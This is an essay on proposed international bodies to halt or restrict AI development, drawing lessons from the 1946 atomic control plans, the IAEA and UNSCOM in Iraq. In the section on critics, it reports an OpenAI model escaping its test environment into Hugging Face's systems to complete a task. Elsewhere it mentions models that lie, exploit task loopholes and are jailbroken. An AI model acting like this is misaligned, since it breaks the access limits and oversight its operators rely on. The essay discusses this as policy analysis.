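# International institutions whose mandate is to halt or restrict AI development

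## What it means to halt AI by international agreement

An international halt on AI would be an agreement among states to stop making AI systems more capable, with no fixed end date. A pause is a milder version that is short or conditional. Proposals for a halt usually include an institution to run it, with a mandate to stop or limit work on AI but not to do the work itself or tell anyone what to build. Its main purpose would be to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

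As of December 2026, no international institution has a mandate to halt or restrict AI development. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a recurring policy dialogue, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces to a UN advisory body's September 2024 report. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states taking part, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel gives advice and the dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither can forbid anything. Governments also disagree about whether to go further. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?*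 (2026) reported that the United States still opposed global controls, while China was open to oversight within the UN.

Campaigners have asked for much more. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the early signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* puts the total at over 50,000. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) reports that, in a poll the institute released with the statement,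 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This figure calls for some caution because the poll came from the campaign itself.

### How developers build frontier AI, and where states could intervene

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by using specialised chips to run huge amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changing the weights to improve the results. Running the finished model is called inference. The size of a training run is measured by the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Progress depends on chips, training runs, algorithms and researchers,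 and a state could restrict any of these.

Of the inputs to AI development, chips are the easiest to count because few companies make them. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, pointed out that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the most advanced ones, on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and largely to designs by the American firm Nvidia. The data centres that house the chips are also hard to hide. The largest known one, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chips already sold are the main difficulty. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, noted that smuggled chips leave few records and that states may refuse to open military data centres. Even if untracked chips are only a small share of the world's total, there may be enough of them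 for a dangerous training run.

A cap on training runs would limit the computation, measured in FLOP, that anyone may use to train a model. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a single cluster of a few chips. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can copy it like any other file (the weights of the top open models come to about a terabyte), and nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Proponents therefore want to stop such models before training, because controlling them afterwards would mean monitoring very small clusters all over the world.

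A fixed cap on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Better methods reach the same capability with less compute each year, and estimates that Barnett collected put the yearly reduction between threefold and sixtyfold. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24 in a little over four years at the slowest rate, and in just over one year at the fastest. Progress can also come in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own. A halt meant to last more than a few months would therefore have to cover research as well as training. A rule that covered only finished models would also miss most of the computing that laboratories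 do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went into the final training runs of the models it released.

To restrict research, states would have to track researchers. Scher and colleagues put the number of people able to advance the frontier in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to be useful. But some of these researchers could move to a country outside the agreement or into a classified programme. A larger difficulty is that AI now does part of the research, and a register of human experts becomes less useful as AI does more of it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* recorded that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) had recently been doubling about every month.

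The tools for halting AI by international agreement are at very different stages of development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) found no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or verifiably closing a chip factory. Chips that would report their own location or enforce limits on their own use received its lowest grade, which is for measures without a working prototype.

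### Restraining, licensing and developing

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, and its enforcement model groups bans with licensing. The two are worth separating, because a body with a mandate to restrain bans or caps an activity, while a licensing or regulating body allows it on conditions. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, responding to a Chinese proposal of July 2025, sketched one such regulating body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries obtain the technology. A body with a mandate to develop builds AI itself, as in the various plans for a "CERN for AI" that would pool researchers and computers as the European physics laboratory does.

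In practice the three approaches overlap. The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, bans large training runs, but according to MIRI's *Summary* the agreement's technical body could authorise specialised runs for purposes such as medicine. That body would then be issuing licences. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international agency to license every training run above a certain size, and that agency could impose a ban by approving none. Miotti has proposed a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI laboratory, with a moratorium on large systems for everyone outside the consortium.

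Even the 2025 statement can be read in two ways. A signatory writing in Asia Times called it a demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both can be right, because a safety requirement that nobody knows how to meet is in effect a ban until someone learns how. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) offers a more practical approach, a scale with four settings: no monitoring, monitoring alone, monitoring with some restrictions, and prohibition. One agency could apply different settings to different hardware and kinds of work. The mandate to develop AI fits this scale less easily, because a body that builds advanced AI, unlike one that only restrains others, ends up owning the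 capability it denies to everyone else.

### Five powers

A body that restricts AI development needs five powers: to define what is banned, monitor compliance, judge violations, enforce the ban and lift it. MIRI's draft provides for all five, and any other design must also assign them, whether to an agency, a few powerful states or each party on its own.

An agreement to halt AI development must set its limit in terms of something measurable, such as compute or capability. Inspectors can estimate compute before a training run begins, but it is only a proxy for danger. Capability is closer to what people fear, but developers discover it after the system exists, and Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to predict it. Because algorithms improve, whoever sets a limit in FLOP must also be able to change it, which would change every party's obligations.

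Monitoring powers cover chips, buildings and research. Even a state with no secret data centre has to convince its rivals of that without showing them everything in its military facilities.

Evidence of a violation will often be ambiguous, so somebody has to judge it. A large data centre might be training a forbidden model, mining bitcoin or streaming films, and both the accuser and the accused will want to be the one who decides which.

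Proposed enforcement ranges from diplomatic protest and sanctions to, in the harshest proposals, sabotage or military force. Whether any of it works depends on breakout time, which is how long a state leaving the agreement needs to build what the agreement banned. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more. In their plan, they keep the chips and accept a shorter breakout time, because dismantling them would also take away AI services that people already use.

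The power to lift the ban gets the least attention in public campaigns. When the Future of Life Institute asked in 2023 for a six-month pause on training the largest models, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* predicted a fight near the expiry date over whether to extend, end or replace the moratorium. The 2025 statement avoids that fight because it has no expiry date, but it does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus or measure public buy-in. If development could not resume without one state's agreement, that state could keep the ban in place alone.

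### Why proponents want a halt, and want it everywhere

The argument for a halt starts with how developers make AI systems. They train a modern system by adjusting hundreds of billions of weights or more, rather than writing its behaviour directly, and nobody can tell from the weights what it will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, conclude that developers cannot reliably give such a system the goals they intend. They point out that developers have not solved easier versions of the problem either, since users can still get current models to give forbidden answers, and models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie. People might be unable to correct a serious failure in a system far more capable than they are.

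Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, supposing that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about something with no precedent, but proponents of a halt argue that even a 10% risk of extinction justifies stopping. Others might support a halt for different reasons, such as mass unemployment, war between AI powers or the concentration of power in a few hands. Proponents want to act now because, they argue, nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerously capable system, and the spread of chips and better algorithms makes a later halt harder. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

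A halt needs to be international because a state that stops alone gives up its lead and prevents very little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together, without enforcement elsewhere, the halt might last a couple of years before someone else overtook them. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best model with downloadable weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. Barnett argues that governments that only want to slow or steer AI would also fall behind if they acted alone, and would need largely the same monitoring of chips.

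Miotti thinks states can agree to a halt because no country gains from a technology that would overpower its own security forces. This argument holds only if governments believe they would lose control. A government that expects to keep control of superintelligence has a strong reason to build it first, and to suspect that its rivals think the same.

### Why others reject it

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on the social and economic impact of AI, replied to Miotti in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He doubts every step of Miotti's argument. He argues that intelligence is a bundle of different competencies, so it makes little sense to speak of a machine passing the human level. He also argues that self-improvement runs into limits, just as no browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it, and that AI systems have no goals apart from those people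 give them. His example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to complete the task it had been set. It then reported its results.

The argument that improvement has limits is weaker than it looks, because those limits could be far above human ability. The escape is harder to judge because, although Kaplan is right that the model showed no wish for freedom, it pursued an assigned goal by means that nobody approved, which is the behaviour that proponents of a halt worry about.

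His objection about lost benefits does not depend on any of that. An AI that can help design a virus can also help design the vaccine, and Kaplan expects self-driving vehicles to remove 80 to 90 percent of the toll from road accidents, which kill over a million people a year. MIRI's draft would leave current systems running and permit narrow tools, including self-driving cars. The world would still lose whatever more capable general systems might have discovered, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan. If superintelligence is far off or harmless, that loss would bring no benefit.

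Kaplan would rather regulate what people do with AI and use benevolent AI to counter malevolent AI. Societies handled cars and aircraft in roughly this way, by learning from accidents. Scher and colleagues reply that attacking sometimes takes far fewer resources than defending, possibly including with biological weapons, and that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may go unstopped for a time. The underlying disagreement is about whether anyone would still be able to learn from the worst accident. Some critics also fear that whoever had the power to stop AI would use it to rule.

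Critics also object that a halt would not work. Brookings argued in 2023 that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to get and have endless legitimate uses, whereas uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few. It added that an American moratorium would not bind anyone abroad. Proponents accept the second point and take it as a reason to include every country, but they reject the first. Miotti compares making advanced AI to making nuclear weapons, a large industrial process that leaves traces at every stage.

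## Atomic energy: whether to inspect a ban or own the technology

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how to prevent an arms race in atomic bombs, which only the United States then had. Both governments said they wanted a ban, but they disagreed about what else an international body would have to control, whether a great power could block punishment for violations, and whether the ban or the controls should come first. This was the first full argument over whether an institution can restrain a technology just by forbidding part of it and sending inspectors.

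The American position grew out of a study by five consultants to the State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. They advised a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants began by looking for a workable system of inspection, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not provide security.

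### Why inspectors could not police a ban alone

They started from the fact that making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve nearly the same steps for much of the way. If states kept the plants and promised only not to build bombs, an inspector would have to judge what each owner intended. A state could convert its plants secretly and attack without warning, so its rivals would have good reason to doubt its promise. Those doubts might push even a state that meant to comply into a secret programme.

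The inspectors' job also looked nearly impossible. They would have to follow uranium along every route from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of scientists, probably including students. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would take such work, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An agency that did no research would soon fall behind, because its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

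The consultants considered banning atomic energy altogether. They rejected this because the world would lose a source of power and a valuable research tool, and because they thought that attempts to suppress scientific curiosity led to inquisitions and wars. But a total ban would have removed the problem of judging intentions, since any reactor would have been a violation. Their case against inspection is therefore strongest where states keep the technology for peaceful use. Only their objections about staff and knowledge apply just as strongly to inspecting a total ban.

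### An authority that owns the dangerous plants

Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. They called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning them into a weapon. States and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence, including medical research and running small reactors. They could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which was plutonium or uranium mixed with an additive that made it unfit for bombs. Each kilowatt from these safer reactors would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous ones that made their fuel, so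 the Authority would produce about half of all atomic power.

Ownership would change what inspectors had to look for. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation whatever its purpose. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". The Authority's engineers would do much of the inspecting while they surveyed deposits or advised the operators of licensed reactors. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the state for access.

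A host country could still seize the plants on its soil, and the consultants admitted that a UN guard would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world so that if one country seized its share, others would have their own. They also counted on early warning, since they estimated that a state would need about a year after a seizure to build enough bombs to be a serious threat (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress).

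Several of the consultants' technical premises proved wrong. They thought that rich uranium deposits occurred only under very special geological conditions, but prospectors later found uranium in unexpected places. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing was impossible in the sense they needed. They also expected no large release of energy from fusion on earth for the foreseeable future, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. Their central premise held, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosive to set it off and no state can make that explosive without starting from uranium. They expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it, but they left open which changes it could make alone and which would need the approval of the Security Council or of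 individual states.

### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but gave it only "dominion" over raw materials, after mining interests objected to international ownership. His main addition was immediate penalties for five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work, which he listed in his speech (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto such penalties, but Baruch said "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

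Baruch's reason was the shortage of time. He said a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. By his figures, spreading the Authority's plants around the world would have shortened the time their host countries needed to build a bomb.

According to Wu, Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties, apparently because they thought such measures politically unworkable at the time. The United States had itself supported the veto in the UN Charter negotiations because it would not let other states order American forces into war. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction after a breakdown was the threat of war. If they are right, Baruch spent much of his effort on a voting rule that would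 have made little difference against a great power.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order, putting the ban before international control. States would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. According to a press account, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, they would also have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations. Each state would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko argued that states had already agreed to prohibit gas and bacteriological warfare, so they could also prohibit a worse weapon. He said a detailed control system would take time to work out even if the talks went well, and he saw no reason to delay the ban until then.

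The Americans considered this order dangerous. They had demobilised quickly while the Soviet Union kept large armies, and Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, warned that giving up the atomic monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. Wu notes that the Soviet Union itself acknowledged there was no guarantee of a second agreement on controls once the first had disposed of the bombs. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

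The Soviet government saw the American order of steps as just as dangerous. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to a survey of raw materials at an early stage, while the United States went on making bombs. The Americans promised to dispose of their bombs once adequate controls were working, but gave no date. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process partway through with little loss. Gromyko told the Security Council that the plan protected one country's monopoly.

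The two sides moved slightly closer on inspection. In July 1946 Gromyko had called the proposed inspections incompatible with sovereignty. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to Soviet documents that the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. But the Soviet Union would accept only periodic inspections of declared plants, without inspectors stationed permanently in the country, and its proposals largely ignored secret plants.

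On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it had effectively failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

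It is hard to tell from this failure whether either design could have worked. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Better rules on inspection or voting would probably not have produced a treaty between these two governments. The dispute over sequence applies more readily to other disarmament plans, because whichever state goes first has to trust the other to follow.

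### What states built instead

Eleven years after Baruch's speech, states created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a much weaker body than his Authority. Under Article II of its Statute, the agency must spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. The agency inspects nuclear plants, but states and companies own and run the mines, enrichment plants and power reactors. When its board finds that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, the board reports this to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

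The IAEA's two tasks conflict, because helping countries acquire reactors adds to the material the agency must monitor. But combining them eases the staffing problem that worried the consultants, because the agency can offer engineers more than police work. It also gives countries without nuclear weapons something in return for letting inspectors in. The IAEA is therefore a poor precedent for a body whose only job is to restrict a technology, which would have no such benefits to offer unless its founders added them.

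The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made inspection a general duty only for members it does not class as nuclear-weapon states. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Those five promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them, and under Article III they accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

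In exchange, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article VI has no deadline, so the states without weapons accepted immediate, verifiable duties in return for a promise nobody can enforce. India has long given this inequality as a reason for not joining. Members may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests.

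This is close to the arrangement that the consultants had rejected. States own the dangerous plants, promise to use them peacefully and let inspectors check, which is why disputes over enrichment, like the one with Iran, can arise. An IAEA article made the same connection, noting that, in today's terms, the consultants did not believe such a treaty would be a sufficient guarantee even if every country joined and nobody had nuclear weapons. Barnard and colleagues had called the prospects "hopeless" if nations carried on intrinsically dangerous activities themselves. So far, that has been too pessimistic. Only four countries beyond the original five have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. Inspection was not the only restraint, because alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged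 many governments.

### Counting plutonium and uranium

IAEA inspectors can check the treaty largely because its subject is a material they can weigh. The basic method, material accountancy, works like a stock check in a warehouse. The operator of a plant declares how much nuclear material was there at the start of a period, how much came in, how much went out and how much is left. The inspectors then calculate:

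material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors test the reported figures for nuclear material by examining records, weighing containers and analysing samples, and they use seals and cameras to watch material between visits. Unaccounted-for material can mean theft, but it can also result from measurement error or from material stuck in pipes.

The IAEA decides how large a discrepancy matters by using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a first nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long it would take to turn each material into a weapon.

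| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month if separated, 3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month if unirradiated, 3 months if irradiated |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 1 year |

The figures leave little margin, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. At a large plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accountancy also covers only the material that inspectors know about, so it would miss a hidden plant with its own supply of uranium.

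Even so, fissile material has properties that make restraint much easier to check. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it, and making it takes large, specialised plants. It cannot be copied, so removing a kilogram leaves the original stock a kilogram short. The amount needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, so although better designs have reduced it somewhat, a limit in kilograms can stay useful for decades.

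### How far the comparison with AI holds

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to fissile material. They may be easier to control than uranium at the point of manufacture, because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, while uranium deposits exist on several continents.

The comparison becomes weaker after chips are manufactured. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like plutonium, because it can be reused after a training run. A stock check also wouldn't reveal the theft of a finished model, since a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. The threshold would also have to fall as algorithms improve. A treaty might set the significant quantity at 10,000 chips, the low end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. If better algorithms then cut the necessary computation threefold a year, the slowest rate in the estimates Barnett collected, about 40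 of the same chips could do the job in the same time after five years. A limit that low would cover small businesses and university departments.

The consultants' main objection also applies to AI, because inspectors of data centres would again have to find out what a lawful building was being used for. States could make having a large cluster a violation in itself, either for everyone or for all but one permitted laboratory, but everyone else would lose the ordinary uses of large clusters. Chips that enforce limits on their own use would be less restrictive. Denatured fuel had the same role in 1946, and the failure of denaturing is a reason not to base a treaty on such chips before they work.

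Zaidi and Dafoe chose the nuclear case because they considered it especially promising to study for AI, but they also list many reasons to distrust the comparison. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. AI was already earning money across the economy when they wrote, while the commercial value of atomic energy was still unclear in the 1940s, so a halt to AI would meet more resistance from business. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb does, but the risk of losing control of an AI system depends on arguments that many people do not accept. They add that AI was more public and international than the secret nuclear work, although this difference has shrunk as leading developers disclose less about their methods.

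Zaidi and Dafoe's point about strategic value may be the most serious problem for a halt. They see no obvious limit beyond which more capable AI would stop being worth having, whereas a state with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains much less from building more. If AI has no such limit, a state that cheats on a halt could keep gaining from it, and its rivals would have reason to fear even a small lead. Miotti's argument that no country gains from a technology it cannot control would answer this, but only for governments that accept it.

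Brookings objects that computing power, unlike uranium, is easy to get. This is a good argument against controlling computers in general, but a weaker one against limiting the largest clusters of specialised chips, at least until better algorithms make smaller clusters dangerous.

The consultants' argument about knowledge is harder to answer. They wanted the Authority to do its own research, including on explosives, because an agency that only enforced prohibitions would not recognise a new route to a weapon. If a halt covered AI research, its inspectors would be looking for methods that nobody could lawfully study. Whistleblowers and intelligence services could tell them about some of these methods. To find the others, the agency would need its own researchers working near the frontier, and the states that signed the halt would have to trust them.

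## What happened to weapons inspectors in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Unlike the IAEA, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had no technology to offer the country it inspected. The Security Council created it in April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait. UNSCOM had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km, and then make sure that Iraq did not rebuild them. The IAEA had the same job for nuclear weapons. Iraq accepted these terms as part of the ceasefire, so it had far less say over its inspectors than a state that joins a treaty by choice.

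### What UNSCOM achieved in Iraq

UNSCOM had broad legal powers. According to UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission*, its teams could go anywhere in Iraq without notice and inspect any number of sites at once. They could copy records, question people, take aerial photographs, remove samples and install cameras. By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had sent more than 250 missions.

Iraq resisted inspections from the start. It gave incomplete declarations and secretly destroyed many weapons, which left the inspectors with no reliable way to count them. It hid the existence of its biological weapons programme until 1995. That year Hussein Kamel, the general in charge of military industry, defected, and Iraq handed over a large archive kept at a chicken farm. Inspectors also found a telephone directory for the military industries and used it to work out which factories belonged to which programme.

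In 1999 the Council asked a panel of experts under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, to assess Iraq's disarmament. In *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, Amorim (1999) reported that UNSCOM had destroyed or accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles. It had also supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and over 600 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq had already used or destroyed many of these weapons before UNSCOM accounted for them. UNSCOM (1998) counted only 48 missiles and 38,537 chemical munitions destroyed under its own supervision.

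The panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", but it listed gaps, including 550 mustard-agent shells that Iraq claimed to have lost and much of the biological programme. It also accepted that no inspection of a whole country can prove the absence of things that are easy to hide, and that how much doubt to tolerate is a political decision. The panel included UNSCOM and IAEA staff, so it was not fully independent. But after the 2003 invasion, an American-led search team found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. This supported the panel's conclusion that most of the programmes were gone, which inspectors had been unable to prove.

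Monitoring also seems to have stopped Iraq from restarting banned weapons work. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), a history by UNSCOM's successor, Iraq abandoned some secret missile projects once monitoring was fully running. It resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country.

### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

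UNSCOM depended on a few governments for most of what it needed. The Council had decided that Iraq would pay for its own disarmament, but until 1996 Iraq refused to sell oil on the UN's terms. In the meantime, UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and voluntary contributions. It spent about $25–30 million a year in cash, and governments provided aircraft, equipment and experts worth roughly twice that.

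In 1998, more than 40 of the 60 or so people in the office of UNSCOM, the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons, were on loan from governments. Its successor, UNMOVIC, later conceded that it was sometimes difficult to show that such people answered only to the commission. An agency inspecting data centres could easily have the same problem, because the people who understand frontier AI work in a handful of countries.

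UNSCOM also needed secret intelligence, because Iraq was hiding weapons. With the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders, inspectors used radio scanners to listen for Iraqi orders to move or conceal them. In *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported that the United States had used equipment installed by inspectors to monitor President Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, on and off for nearly three years. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported that American officials described the intelligence they received as a by-product of the inspectors' work. This is plausible as far as it goes, because the units that hid the weapons also protected the president.

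In March 1996 UNSCOM, with Iraq's consent, began sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. The messages were mostly routine army business, and UNSCOM neither authorised the operation nor benefited from it. One American official said Washington had not wanted to rely on a multinational body that might stop operating.

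Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians kept taking the relays apart and should have noticed anything unusual. But the American government's response makes the report more credible. In January 1999, a senior official flatly denied placing American agents on UN teams. In March, government spokesmen would not repeat the denial. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quoted a White House spokesman who said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known.

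UNSCOM had few defences against this. It could not do its job without the people and equipment that the Council had encouraged governments to provide. Amorim's panel later recommended an "enforceable" contract for every employee, which suggests that the existing contracts had given UNSCOM little control.

Sharing all the intelligence with every member would not have solved the problem either. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) quotes Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official, as saying that letting the French, Chinese and Russians see secret information "would kill it". An agency facing a state determined to cheat needs intelligence that only a few states can collect, and those states will not show it to everyone who has to trust the agency's findings.

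### The bombing of December 1998

Iraq suspended weapons inspections in August 1998 and blocked monitoring in October. On 14 November it promised to cooperate fully, just in time to avert an American and British attack. A month later the two inspecting bodies disagreed about whether it had done so.

Annan (1998) sent both reports to the Council with the *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*. Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA wrote that Iraq had cooperated enough for his inspectors to do their work. Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, wrote that Iraq "did not provide the full cooperation it promised". Butler acknowledged that Iraq had cooperated with most monitoring inspections. But Iraq had refused to hand over important documents, delayed a search of a Ba'ath Party building until the inspectors gave up, and kept a team out of another site because it was a Friday.

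Annan gave the Council three options, none of which involved force. The Council could decide there was no basis for a full review of Iraq's disarmament, give Iraq more time, or go ahead with the review anyway.

The United States and Britain began striking Iraq while the Council was still discussing the two reports. According to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*, they had ordered their forces on 13 December to attack three days later, expecting a negative report. Over 70 hours, the two countries fired about 415 cruise missiles and flew 650 sorties against more than 100 targets.

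Iraq's delegate at the UN Security Council's *3955th meeting* (1998) called Butler's report a pretext for aggression. According to the United Nations (1998) summary of his speech, he complained that Butler had picked out five incidents from 300 and had withdrawn the inspectors without the Council's approval to clear the way for the attack. Butler denied conspiring with Washington and said his report "danced to nobody's tune". The order of 13 December means that two governments began preparing to enforce the inspectors' findings before receiving them, but it does not prove Butler wrong, because anyone following Iraq's behaviour could have expected a bad report.

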